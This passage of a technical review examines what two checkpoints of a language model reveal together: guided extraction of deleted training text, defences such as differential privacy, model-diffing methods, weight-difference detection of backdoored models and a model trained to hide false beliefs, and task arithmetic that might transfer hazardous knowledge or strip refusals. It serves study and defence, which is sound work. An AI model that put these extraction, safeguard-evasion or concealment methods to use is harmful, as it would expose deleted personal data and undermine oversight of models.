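log q = log p_del + w (log p_orig − log p_del), where w = 1/λ.

The number w is the guidance. When w = 1, the formula returns the original model. When w is above 1, it extrapolates past the original model, exaggerating whatever the deletion changed. If the original model had memorised the text only weakly, λ is small and the attacker needs a larger w.

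With w = 2, the formula amounts to squaring the original probability, dividing by the post-deletion one, and rescaling so that the results add up to one. Suppose a deleted medical record continues with a diagnosis, and only three tokens are plausible:

| Next token | Original | After deletion | Original² ÷ after | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diabetes | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.417 | 0.29 |
| psoriasis | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.900 | 0.62 |
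| asthma | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.133 | 0.09 |

Either model alone would rank "diabetes" first because it is a common diagnosis. But deleting the record cut the probability of "psoriasis" to a third of its earlier value, and combining the two models' predictions ranks "psoriasis" first. The attacker adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

Dividing by a small number can make the results for very rare tokens misleadingly large. If a nonsense token had a probability of one in a million in the original model and one in ten trillion afterwards, its entry in the fourth column would be 10, far larger than the entry for "psoriasis". Such tiny probabilities are mostly noise. Wu and colleagues therefore apply a token filter, which keeps only tokens whose probability in the original model is at least a set fraction of the top token's. The filter relies on the original model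 having retained some trace of the text, but without such a trace there would have been little reason to delete anything.

They fine-tuned two public models, Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, on three collections of text, then repeated the fine-tuning without a randomly chosen tenth of the data. MUSE consists of BBC news articles, and TOFU of questions and answers about invented authors, where the attacker knows the question. WMDP is best known as a test of hazardous knowledge, but the text used here came from papers in general biology. The table gives the share of deleted passages that each attack recovered exactly:

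| Text | Model | Post-deletion only | Original only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| MUSE | Llama-2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| TOFU | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| TOFU | Llama-2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| WMDP | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
| WMDP | Llama-2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The post-deletion column shows that the retraining worked when the retrained model is considered alone. The joint risk, which is the increase in recovery over using the original alone, ranges from 2.5 to 12.3 percentage points. On MUSE, the attack more than doubled exact recovery from Phi-1.5 but added only 5.4 points for Llama-2-7B, where more than a third of the passages could already be recovered from the original alone.

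The researchers also made 1,000 artificial medical notes, trained a model on them, and then made a second version with 100 of the notes deleted. An attacker who knew the patient's name and the dates recovered exact copies of 14% of the deleted notes from the original model alone and 21% using both versions.

### How far the extraction result reaches

The advantage of having both checkpoints gradually disappeared when Wu and colleagues trained the original model for longer, so that it memorised more. An attacker gains little from a second checkpoint if the first already reproduces the text when prompted. But memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, because on WMDP the second checkpoint helped far less with Llama-2-7B than with Phi-1.5, even though Llama-2-7B had memorised slightly less.

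Both models are small by current standards, and in every test the deleted text came from the fine-tuning data. A passage leaves a much stronger trace when it is one of a few thousand used several times in fine-tuning than when it appears once among trillions of pretraining tokens. Varying the share of deleted data had only a minor effect, which suggests that the attack detects individual passages rather than a general shift in the model. Nobody has shown that the attack works when a developer removes one person's records from the pretraining data and retrains the model from scratch.

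A more serious problem is that the only baseline Wu and colleagues used was a single model generating text unaided. Both fine-tuned models descend from public ones, so an attacker with only the original fine-tuned model could have contrasted it with its public ancestor before any deletion. The keyboard experiments suggest that this contrast would reveal something. In the terms of the earlier definition, Wu and colleagues compared V(A, B) with V(A), but both sets should include the public ancestor. Some of the gain they attribute to deletion may therefore have been available before it.

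They also describe an attacker who never had the original model's weights but saved its output probabilities during an earlier extraction attempt. This seems much weaker than having both models. In the worked example, the earlier attempt would have continued from "diabetes", which the original model rated as more likely. Once the guided attack chooses "psoriasis", it needs the original's probabilities for a sentence the attacker never queried. Unless the attacker had explored many branches in advance, the saved probabilities don't cover anything after the first point where the second checkpoint changes the answer. Since most interfaces also reveal few probabilities or none, the full attack is mainly a concern for published weights.

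Approximate unlearning leaked less than full retraining under this attack. On TOFU with Phi-1.5, exact recovery using both models was between 7.3% and 9.0% for six approximate methods, compared with 12.0% for full retraining. Full retraining produces a cleaner contrast in the outputs because the missing text is the only deliberate difference between the models. The lower rates are only a weak reason to prefer approximate methods. Most of them badly damaged the model, which distorted the comparison, and the one that kept the model most useful also leaked the most. Approximate methods also leave the kind of weight difference that Du and colleagues exploited.

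### Hiding the change

Wu and colleagues added unrelated text to the retraining run, ten times as much as they had deleted. This more than doubled the computation required but reduced extraction only slightly, which agrees with the earlier finding about updates.

The order of training can matter more. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues continued training a model on data that included a planted phrase, then on public text, and treated only the final version as released. The phrase's score fell from 3.27 to 0.26. This approach requires the developer to run an extra round of training and keep the intermediate checkpoint private. It is promising but not yet an established defence, because the test used only one kind of planted phrase in a small model.

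A developer who serves the model through an interface can limit what it returns, but evidence conflicts on how much this protects the training data. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that revealing only the updated model's most likely tokens made the extracted phrases less specific to the private data, which they considered promising. Chen and colleagues found almost no benefit. When their classifier revealed only its highest probability, one attack's AUC fell from 0.976 to 0.947. The two attacks need different information. Extracting a phrase means searching among unlikely tokens, which a short list hides, whereas testing one known record may require only a small change in one probability.

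Returning only the predicted category, without a probability, lowered the same attack's score to 0.546. The equivalent for a chatbot is to return only text. Even this may not stop a patient attacker, since Chen and colleagues cite work showing that repeated queries can recover much of the hidden probabilities.

In *WARP*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025) propose a defence for approximate unlearning when weights are published. It disguises the weight difference using what they call weight teleportation. The method shares only its name with the Wisconsin technique for estimating data mixtures.

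A model's weights can change a lot without changing the function it computes. In a common type of network, for example, one can double all the weights leading into a unit and halve all those leading out of it. Teleportation makes changes like this during unlearning to shrink the gradients of the deleted examples, because examples with large gradients are the easiest to detect afterwards. It also chooses changes that move the weights further from the original. The main version restricts the changes to directions that barely affect predictions on the remaining data, rather than using changes that preserve the function exactly.

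Maheri and colleagues tested the defence on image models with six unlearning methods. Their output-only attack queries just the unlearned model, so the attack that uses the weights of both versions is the relevant one here:

| Unlearning method | AUC without teleportation | AUC with teleportation |
|---|---|---|
| PGU | 0.659 | 0.533 |
| SCRUB | 0.700 | 0.657 |
| SalUn | 0.721 | 0.705 |
| BadTeacher | 0.938 | 0.907 |

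For PGU, the defence removed about 79% of the attacker's advantage over random guessing (the paper's headline figure is 92%). For BadTeacher, it removed very little, and the deleted images remained easy to identify. In a separate test with a different unlearning method, the defence made reconstructions of deleted photographs from the weight difference noticeably worse. It lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point in the tests of its main version.

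This may not stop extraction from a language model. An exact symmetry leaves every output unchanged, so it cannot affect an attack that compares outputs, such as the one by Wu and colleagues. The main version can alter outputs on the deleted data, but nobody has tested it against that attack. An attacker who knows about the symmetries might also try to realign the two sets of weights before subtracting. Disguising the weights well enough to stop attackers would also hinder outside researchers who compare weights to find out how a model's behaviour has changed.

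### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is the only one of these defences that comes with a mathematical guarantee. A training procedure F satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible results,

Pr[F(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[F(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. ε is the privacy loss. When ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, and an attacker can learn almost nothing about one record. When ε is 5, the factor is about 148, which is a weak theoretical guarantee, although real attacks often achieve less than it permits.

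The differential privacy guarantee extends to several releases. If one model can shift the probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and a separately trained model by at most e^ε₂, then together they can shift them by at most the product, e^(ε₁+ε₂), so the privacy losses add. Two models with an ε of 2 each allow a factor of about 7 separately and about 55 together. A developer who reports only the newest model's privacy loss therefore understates what someone with both models can learn about a person whose record is in both training sets.

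A developer can publish every intermediate checkpoint from a single differentially private training run without weakening the privacy guarantee. The usual procedure limits the size of each record's gradient and adds random noise at every step. Its standard analysis already assumes that the attacker sees the weights after each step, so the final ε covers the whole sequence.

If the developer deletes a person's record and retrains from scratch with fresh randomness, the new run never uses that record, so it adds nothing to the person's privacy loss (though a new release may reveal that somebody asked for deletion). Adding the two runs' privacy losses together therefore overstates the person's total loss. Their protection depends entirely on how privately the developer trained the original model, and adding noise only to the retraining run provides no guarantee. When Wu and colleagues added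 enough noise to the retraining, extraction fell to roughly what the original model alone allowed, but the new model was barely more useful than one without any fine-tuning.

Training with differential privacy from the start also greatly reduced accuracy in these experiments. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained small models on about 900,000 tokens with a planted phrase. At an ε of 5, the phrase's score dropped from 3.94 to 0.00045, but the model's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from about 23% to 12%. The models mostly predicted very common words, so the drop in the phrase's score is hard to attribute to privacy alone. Even at an ε of 111, where the formal guarantee is meaningless, accuracy was only 13%. Such a small dataset is an unfavourable test because each record contributes a larger share of what the model learns, and the noise has to hide that contribution.

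A guarantee for one record also does not cover a whole update, because the privacy loss for a group of k records can grow to k times ε. A developer could choose an ε small enough to protect the whole update, but the updated model would then have to behave almost as if it had not been trained on the new data. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues point out that such a model could not be much more useful than the old one.

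## Finding what a developer added or removed

Model diffing aims to find out how training changed a model, which does not require recovering any of the training text. If a company fine-tunes a model on internal sales memos, an outsider might notice that the model now recommends the company's products but not learn a single sentence of the memos. Conversely, the training data can cover a subject without diffing finding any related change. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) compared the open model OLMo with its base model. Political content made up between 1.7% and 3.7% of the fine-tuning data they sampled, yet none of the changes they found concerned politics. They suggest that data on a subject may not be enough to change how a model behaves.

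Researchers usually test a diffing method by fine-tuning a model to have a known quirk and checking whether the method finds it. Four quirks recur in these tests. Some models learn a false fact, such as that professional bakers set the oven to 450°F. Others train on bad medical or financial advice, which makes them behave badly on other subjects too. A third kind plays a guessing game in which it must not say a secret word, and a fourth becomes fond of cats by training on lists of numbers.

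### Differences in internal activations

Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. Two versions of a model produce slightly different activations for the same text, and the difference reflects what training changed.

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through both versions of each model and averaged the differences in activations at each of the first five tokens. Averaging cancels most of what depends on the particular text and leaves any constant shift from the fine-tuning. To interpret this average, they translated it into the tokens the model associates with it and, separately, added an enlarged copy to the fine-tuned model's activations while it was writing. When they added the enlarged copy to the baking model's activations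 and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model began describing a method for baking cakes.

They had GPT-5 act as an automated investigator and use these results to work out what each of 33 test models had learned. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the investigator had identified the broad subject, while a 4 or 5 required specific details.

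| What the investigator had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, up to 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, up to 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

Using activation differences clearly worked better than asking questions. But each question went to both models, so even the investigator in the last row had two checkpoints. The experiment does not show what an investigator could have learned from the fine-tuned model alone.

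The trace was also unusually easy to detect in the test models. Every training document in a set was about the same subject, so the model could reduce its error by favoring that subject slightly in any context. Adding one-tenth as much ordinary text as training documents weakened the trace considerably, and when the amounts were equal, the investigator's average score was no longer above 2 for any model tested. Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace. The method also worked when the researchers compared a fine-tuned chat model with its base model instead of the chat model it came from, so an investigator does not always need the immediate predecessor.

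### Features shared by two models or exclusive to one

A crosscoder is a small extra network that describes the activations of two models, here a base model and a chat model, with a single dictionary of features. Ideally each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as an apology or a request for something harmful. Each feature has one direction in the base model and another in the chat model. For a given text, the crosscoder selects a few features, gives each a strength, and adds up their directions, scaled by strength, to approximate each model's activations. If a feature doesn't help describe the base model, its base direction should shrink to zero.

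Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions, d_base and d_chat:

Δ = ½ × [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

A score of 0 means that only the base model seems to have the feature, 0.5 means that both have it equally, and 1 means that only the chat model seems to have it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that a list of features scoring near 1 can consist mostly of features that chat training did not add.

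The original crosscoder can make a concept that chat training only strengthened look new. To keep its descriptions short, it applies a penalty to the length of every direction it uses, so it drops a direction whenever the penalty exceeds the improvement in accuracy. Suppose a concept has a true length of 3 in the chat model and 1 in the base model, and the penalty is 2 per unit of length. For the chat model, the crosscoder minimises (3 − x)² + 2x, which gives a length of 2. For the base model, it minimises (1 − x)² + 2x, which gives a length of 0. These lengths produce a score of 1, which falls in the range from 0.9 to 1 that counts as exclusive to the chat model, whereas the true lengths produce a score of 0.83.

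A second error can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared feature, or with a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that respond to the same text. The penalty is the same either way. If the crosscoder learns the two separate features, they look like one addition and one removal, even though the concept hasn't changed.

Minder and colleagues checked for both errors by testing whether each supposedly chat-only feature also helped to explain the base model's activations. In a small Gemma model, the original crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed the test. A newer design called BatchTopK largely avoids the problem by allowing only a fixed number of features to be active across a batch of text, instead of penalising length. Its chat-only features were easier to interpret. One responded to false statements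 by the user, and several responded to different kinds of request that the model refuses. However, the new crosscoder still missed much of the difference between the two models. Adding all its features to the base model's activations closed 59% of the gap between the models' output probabilities over full responses, while adding the part of the activations that it did not capture closed slightly more.

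Crosscoders can also miss rare features that only one model has. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that they favour features both models use, because they have to describe both models well. A rare feature found in only one model does little to improve the overall description.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, tried to correct this. They reserved 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models, and trained the crosscoder to predict the difference in activations from those features alone. They also had each model respond to ordinary prompts and ran the responses through both models, which brings out differences that web text might not. They tested ten models with up to 9 billion weights: six trained on harmful advice, two trained on false facts, one that plays the guessing game and one that states a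 preference for cats. For each model, they examined the three features that appeared most exclusive to it, and counted a success if changing one of them changed the relevant behaviour.

Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. An earlier design with a reserved set of shared features succeeded on six, and two versions of BatchTopK succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both counts for one of them). The activation-difference method did about as well as Delta-Crosscoder on three of the four kinds of quirk and better on the cat model, but its scores were the best published ones from a different test. Kassem and colleagues also ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of a model. On a similar scale, where 0.5 means shared, every feature in the reserved part scored between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method correctly found no difference. A harder check would use two models trained separately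 on the same data, which differ only by chance.

### Differences in output probabilities

A simpler approach uses only the models' outputs. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary web text through both models and compared the scores each gave to possible next tokens, before softmax converted them to probabilities. At every position they listed the tokens whose scores had risen most, then found the tokens that appeared on the most lists.

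Comparing the checkpoints' next-token scores picks up changes that would not show in generated text. If fine-tuning raises the score of "cake" by 5 after a sentence about the weather, the word becomes roughly 150 times as likely. A token that started at one in ten million would still almost never appear. But if the same increase occurs after thousands of unrelated sentences, "cake" ends up near the top of a count of the tokens whose scores rose most.

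In tests on models with planted false facts, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than activation differences did, and it helped an automated investigator more. The advantage held even when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as planted text, a mixture on which the activation method had failed. Diff Mining needs scores for unlikely tokens, so for now it is mainly suited to models with published weights.

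Kocher and colleagues also tried Diff Mining on a model built for an auditing game. Its developers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI training rewards, such as that recipes score better when they contain chocolate, and then to hide them. Diff Mining surfaced tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". However, the researchers already had the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to it. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would have a useful lead but would still have to find out what the model believed about it. The results also depended on the text used for the comparison. For example, Spanish text surfaced colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

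### Descriptions written by another model

The remaining method needs only the text that the models generate. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 questions from real chatbot users. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, software grouped similar differences, and a language model summarised each group as a claim, such as that one model uses tables more often. The researchers then tested the claims on 500 new questions.

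The language-model method and a feature-based method performed about equally well at making claims that held up on new questions and at making interesting ones. The main difference was that the language model described behaviour more abstractly. For example, where it reported that one model "uses tables to present organized and structured information", the feature-based method reported more pipe and hyphen characters.

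Neither method in this study had access to the activations of the models under comparison. Like the language model, the feature-based method used only the answers, which it ran through a third model to look for features that were more common in one set. The study therefore does not show that a language model can replace a crosscoder.

Both methods found that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful recommendations, even though only 3.4% of its new answers contained them. Only the language model reported that the trained model's answers had shrunk from an average of about 496 tokens to 68. Both methods also found undocumented differences between two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and a manual check confirmed that the share of answers containing tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. But neither detected that another model had been trained to assume its user is a woman.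 They correctly reported that its answers were shorter and sometimes garbled, but these were only side effects of the training. The assumption never appeared in the answers, so no method that reads only text could have found it in them.

### Looking for something removed

Nearly all of these test models had something added, and removals may be harder to detect. A narrow addition can affect text on any subject, but missing knowledge may affect only text that requires it. Diff Mining counts only tokens whose scores rise. Swapping the two models would make it count tokens whose scores fall, but Kocher and colleagues tested only additions. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they left base-only features, where a removal should show up, "relatively unexplored".

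Zhong and Raghunathan provide the clearest test, on three models that had undergone approximate unlearning. They used singular value decomposition to split the weight difference into directions ordered by size, and kept the largest. They recorded how far ordinary conversations moved the activations along each direction, then flagged anything outside that range. This method caught 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in a model that had unlearned the books, and 95% of harmful requests in a model protected by circuit breaking. In a model that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity, it caught only 36% of questions on those subjects. It wrongly flagged less than 2% of ordinary conversations.

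An outsider could use the same method without knowing what the developer had removed. Among a large set of ordinary conversations, many of those that moved the first model furthest along these directions were about Harry Potter, which gives the subject away. The second checkpoint may have been unnecessary for the other two models, because they produced nonsense when asked about the removed material. Anyone who happened to ask would have noticed. (The directions can also help to restore some of the removed knowledge.)

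Other tests are scarce. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) applies a BatchTopK crosscoder to models before and after unlearning, mainly to predict side effects, and interprets some of the changes as the suppression or removal of the original's features. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) compares unlearned models with both the original and a model retrained without the data. It uses several training runs of each, because even models that differ only in their random starting point may not develop the same features. Some features would therefore also differ by chance between a filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart. None of these studies tests a diffing method on such a pair, though the Deep Ignorance models are an obvious candidate.

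If an attacker who wants the removed knowledge can get it by querying the original checkpoint, even a perfect diffing method would add little. Diffing could do more damage when the removal itself is confidential, for example if it reveals that a particular person asked for deletion.

### What the unlearned model reveals alone

The single-checkpoint baseline here is what someone can learn from the unlearned model without the original. They may at least be able to tell that unlearning took place. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, found traces of unlearning in models' answers even to prompts unrelated to the removed material.

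Identifying what the developer removed is harder. In *FUMA*, Mou, Deepak and colleagues at Stanford made Llama 2 unlearn the answer to one question, then showed an attacker five questions and asked which it was. The work later appeared as *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (2025). Across 101 unlearned models, the attacks picked the right question this often:

| Attack | Correct |
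|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 reads the model's answers | 22.5% |
| Model's error on its own sampled answers | 22.7% |
| Size of the gradient, using the weights | 40.5% |
| Gradient in the LoRA correction relative to the other weights | 99.0% |

The first three rows suggest that an attacker with only text or output probabilities learns almost nothing. The attack's apparent success against a single checkpoint in the last row depends on the developer publishing the unlearning as a separate LoRA correction. The attacker can leave out the correction and run the original model, so they effectively have both checkpoints. If the developer had added the correction to the weights and published only the sum, the attacker could not separate the correction from the original weights, and the 40.5% figure would be the fairer baseline.

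Even the 40.5% may overstate how well an attacker would do, because the researchers trained the model to forget a single question over 600 passes, which concentrates the change on one target. They did not test an attacker who also has the original model and compares the two models' answers, so the study does not show how much a second checkpoint would add to that figure.

### The comparison with software patches

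Software companies face a similar problem when they release security fixes. Attackers can compare the old program with the new one, find the changed instructions and work out what flaw the fix repairs. They can then attack computers that have not installed the fix. In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible* (2008), Brumley and colleagues automated this process and produced working attacks from fixes to five Microsoft programs.

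A model update could reveal a weakness in a similar way. Suppose a developer learns that a certain disguise gets dangerous requests past a model's refusals, and trains the next version to recognise it. An outsider who found a new feature that responds to the disguise could try the disguise on products that still run the old version. None of the studies described here demonstrates this, but crosscoders have found refusal features, which suggests that it is possible.

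The analogy is weaker in other respects. A software fix may change a few instructions, each with an exact meaning, whereas fine-tuning can change every weight, and no single weight means much. A model update also tends to combine many unrelated improvements, and activation differences worked worst after broad training. An attacker who exploits a software flaw breaks into somebody else's computer, but an attacker with an open-weight model often runs the old version on their own machine, where they can easily remove the refusals and have little need to find a clever way around them. The analogy fits best when the old model is still running inside someone else's service.

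### Uses in auditing

Diffing is probably more useful to an auditor than to most attackers. An attacker who wants help with a particular dangerous task can test a model by asking for it, but an auditor often has to find a problem that nobody has described. For example, a model could pass every standard test and still contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain word or phrase. Finding a backdoor by trial and error could take too long to be practical.

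Zhong and Raghunathan tested their weight-difference method on nine kinds of backdoored model, which refused harmful requests unless the trigger was present. For eight kinds, the method flagged at least 93% of responses to prompts containing the trigger the first time they appeared, with a false alarm rate below 1%. For the ninth, it flagged 67%. The triggers for that kind included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations the researchers used to set the normal range. The method did much better with other trigger words.

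They also compared their method with BEAT, an existing detector that needs only the suspect model's outputs. On five models backdoored through reward-based training, BEAT caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts when allowed 2% false alarms, while the weight-difference method caught at least 98.7% with fewer false alarms. When the researchers analysed the backdoored model's weights without subtracting the base model's, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. This is some of the best evidence that a second checkpoint makes a real difference, in this case to the defender.

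The method recognises a backdoor only when someone uses it, so an auditor examining a model before release would have to come across the trigger in the test conversations. But for a company monitoring a model in use, catching the first attempt to use the backdoor may be enough.

Auditors can also look for weakened safeguards in a modified copy of a model. Giving both versions the same harmful requests reveals only the failures the auditor thinks to test. In the models trained on harmful advice, Delta-Crosscoder found one feature that controlled the bad advice and another that controlled refusals. Strengthening the refusal feature made the models refuse harmless questions, and suppressing it made them answer harmful ones. An auditor who saw that feature near the top of the list would know to check whether the fine-tuning had affected refusals, even if its stated purpose was financial advice.

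Comparing checkpoints can also help verify a removal. Ordinary test scores can mislead because a little fine-tuning can undo approximate unlearning. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* proposes measuring how far the model's internal representations have changed, to help distinguish erased information from suppressed information.

Zhong and Raghunathan examined three popular chat models and found weight differences suggesting that Qwen's developers had put unusual emphasis on emoji. They then gave each model 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used one in half of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The researchers had found no earlier documentation of this tendency, and they discovered it without seeing any of Qwen's training data.

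## Adding and subtracting checkpoints

Someone who has the weights of two checkpoints can add the difference between them to another model, or subtract it, in the hope of carrying over whatever the training changed. This takes no training data and almost no computing time. An attacker might therefore get the effect of training on data that the developer never published, such as documents that teach a dangerous skill.

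### Task arithmetic

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) treated weight differences as reusable parts. They called the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original a task vector, τ. Adding it to any model θ of the same design gives

θ_new = θ + λτ.

A positive λ applies the training and a negative λ reverses it, with the size of λ setting the strength. The researchers picked the value that worked best on held-out examples.

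"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" shows that subtracting the weight changes from fine-tuning can reverse their effect. GPT-2 Large was fine-tuned on toxic online comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic, and the resulting weight changes were then subtracted from the original model. The original's toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and it still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead reduced the figure only to 1.8%. A random weight change of the same size had no effect, so the direction of the change matters.

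Differences can also be added together. When the researchers added two of them to an image classifier, the combined model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models. When they added the differences for all eight of their tasks, it kept 91.2%. This works because differences from unrelated tasks point in nearly perpendicular directions, so they rarely interfere with each other. Adding them is still an approximation, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that combined differences can interact in ways that a simple sum does not predict.

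Suppose an original model has two weights, (3, 5), and unlearning changes them to (1, 6). Subtracting the unlearned model from the original gives (2, −1), and adding that difference to the unlearned model gives back the original, (3, 5). This restores the deleted knowledge without any training, but the attacker gains nothing because they needed the original to compute the difference. Adding half the difference gives (2, 5.5), which is halfway between the two models. Adding double gives (5, 4), which overshoots the original and might exaggerate what was removed, much as the guidance formula does with output probabilities.

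The difference matters only when there is a third model. Suppose the developer later releases a better model, (7, 9), which never learned the dangerous material. Adding the old difference gives (9, 8), a model nobody had before. It might combine the new model's abilities with the old model's dangerous knowledge. But the result may not work at all, since the arithmetic always produces some set of weights, and most sets of weights are useless.

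### When a difference works on another version

The most detailed evidence comes from developers who want to avoid repeating their fine-tuning for every new release. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) subtracted the base version of Llama 3.0 8B from its chat version and added the difference to the Llama 3.1 base model. This raised the Llama 3.1 base model's score on a test of following instructions from 36.4% to 83.3%, slightly above the official Llama 3.1 chat model's 80.5%. Its score on school maths problems rose from 56.6% to 79.8%, against 86.5% for the official chat model. Transfer also worked in the other direction. The Llama 3.0 base model scored 44.7% on competition maths with the Llama 3.1 difference added, compared with 28.8% for the Llama 3.0 chat model.

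To find out how closely related the models must be, Lin and colleagues turned to OLMo 2, an open model with published snapshots from pretraining. They fine-tuned five snapshots on the same maths data and tried each difference on the others. These are the results for the last snapshot on the school maths problems:

| Difference added to the final snapshot | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| From early in the main pretraining stage | 19.6% |
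| From the middle of the main stage | 17.3% |
| From the end of the main stage | 70.3% |
| From the middle of the short second stage | 77.1% |
| Its own fine-tuning | 75.5% |

Adding the nearest snapshot's difference to the final model worked slightly better than fine-tuning that model directly, but adding either of the two earliest differences ruined its performance. All five snapshots come from one training run, so a shared ancestor is not enough for a difference to transfer. Lin and colleagues suggest that transfer works when the two models are linearly connected, which roughly means that every blend of their weights also works well.

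Early snapshots gained little from any borrowed difference. The first scored 13.2% by itself, 19.0% with the best borrowed difference and 45.1% after its own fine-tuning. This should not reassure developers much, because an attacker would normally want to move a difference to a stronger model, not a weaker one.

A difference that fails at first may also be a useful starting point for training. After further fine-tuning, the final snapshot with the earliest difference reached 78.6%, about three points more than without it. Part of that gain may come from a second round of training on the same maths data.

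The number of training steps between two versions is a poor guide to whether a difference will transfer. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA correction for Llama 3.1 8B, then updated the base model on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news, one after another. The correction worked less well at every stage than on the original base, but better than no correction. Of the four stages, it worked best after the last. They think this may be because news is closer to what the model first trained on.

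### Why ancestry matters

The units in a network's layers have no natural order. Two separately trained models may represent the same concept in different units, or in matching units with the sign reversed. Each model works with its own arrangement, but adding their weights position by position assumes that the arrangements match. When they don't, the addition can combine weights that have unrelated roles.

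*Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera, 2026) turns this idea into a mathematical bound on the cosine similarity between LoRA corrections for the same task. Cosine similarity is 1 when two corrections point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If separately pretrained models arrange the units inside their attention layers at random, the similarity between their corrections should typically be no more than about 0.007 for a medium-sized image model. Corrections trained on the same base should tend to point the same way, because they start out moving in the same direction.

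The researchers added together corrections from separately pretrained image models and applied the sum to each model. On average, each model did nearly as well as with its own correction alone. The other models' corrections therefore did almost no harm, but an attacker who applied a difference from an unrelated model would likewise see almost no effect.

There are ways around this. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) realigns a difference to suit a new version before adding it. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) reports moving corrections between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models without any data or training. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (Park and Cho, 2026) doesn't move weights. It records how fine-tuning changes the match between a set of images and captions, then edits a different model to produce the same changes. The edited models gained 74% to 80% as much as they did when edited using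 records of their own fine-tuning. The method needs suitable sample images and has so far worked on models that link text to images or audio, so it is weak evidence about transferring a chatbot's knowledge. Still, these results suggest that shared ancestry makes transfer much easier but isn't strictly required.

### Could dangerous knowledge move this way?

All of the transfers by Lin and colleagues involved harmless skills, and they may not have transferred any facts. Adding the Llama 3.0 difference lowered Llama 3.1's score on a general knowledge test from 66.8% to 65.1%. In another experiment, adding a difference from training on Turkish raised a model's score on a Turkish knowledge test from 27.7% to 43.2%, but the model may have understood the questions better rather than learned new facts.

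A weight difference produced by approximate unlearning seems especially unlikely to work. A little fine-tuning often brings the deleted knowledge back, so the difference probably suppresses the facts rather than containing them. If so, reversing it in a new model that never learned the facts would not add them, because that model has no suppression to remove.

The weight difference between a filtered model and its unfiltered twin should contain the filtered facts, but it would also contain everything else that diverged over two long training runs. The OLMo results give little reason to expect differences between such distant models to be useful. A more plausible source is a model that somebody has briefly fine-tuned on hazardous documents, perhaps to test a safeguard. Its weight difference would be compact and mostly concern the dangerous subject. This is a good reason to keep such test models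 private, even when they are too weak to be dangerous themselves.

None of the studies described here tried to move a dangerous skill to a stronger model, so whether it would work remains open.

### Repairing safeguards

Defenders have tested the same arithmetic more thoroughly. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data is harmless, and people who download a specialised model may have no safety data to repair it with. They can instead add a safety vector, which is the weights of a safe version of a model minus those of an unsafe version.

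The simplest approach adds the whole difference. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, argue that this also adds changes that have nothing to do with safety and damage the model's other abilities. Their method, LSSF, keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the directions most active when the safe model refuses a request. They tested it on a Llama 3.1 model fine-tuned to sort news stories:

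| Version | News stories sorted correctly | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 86% | 4% |
| Whole safety difference added | 69% | 51% |
| Filtered safety difference added | 85% | 100% |

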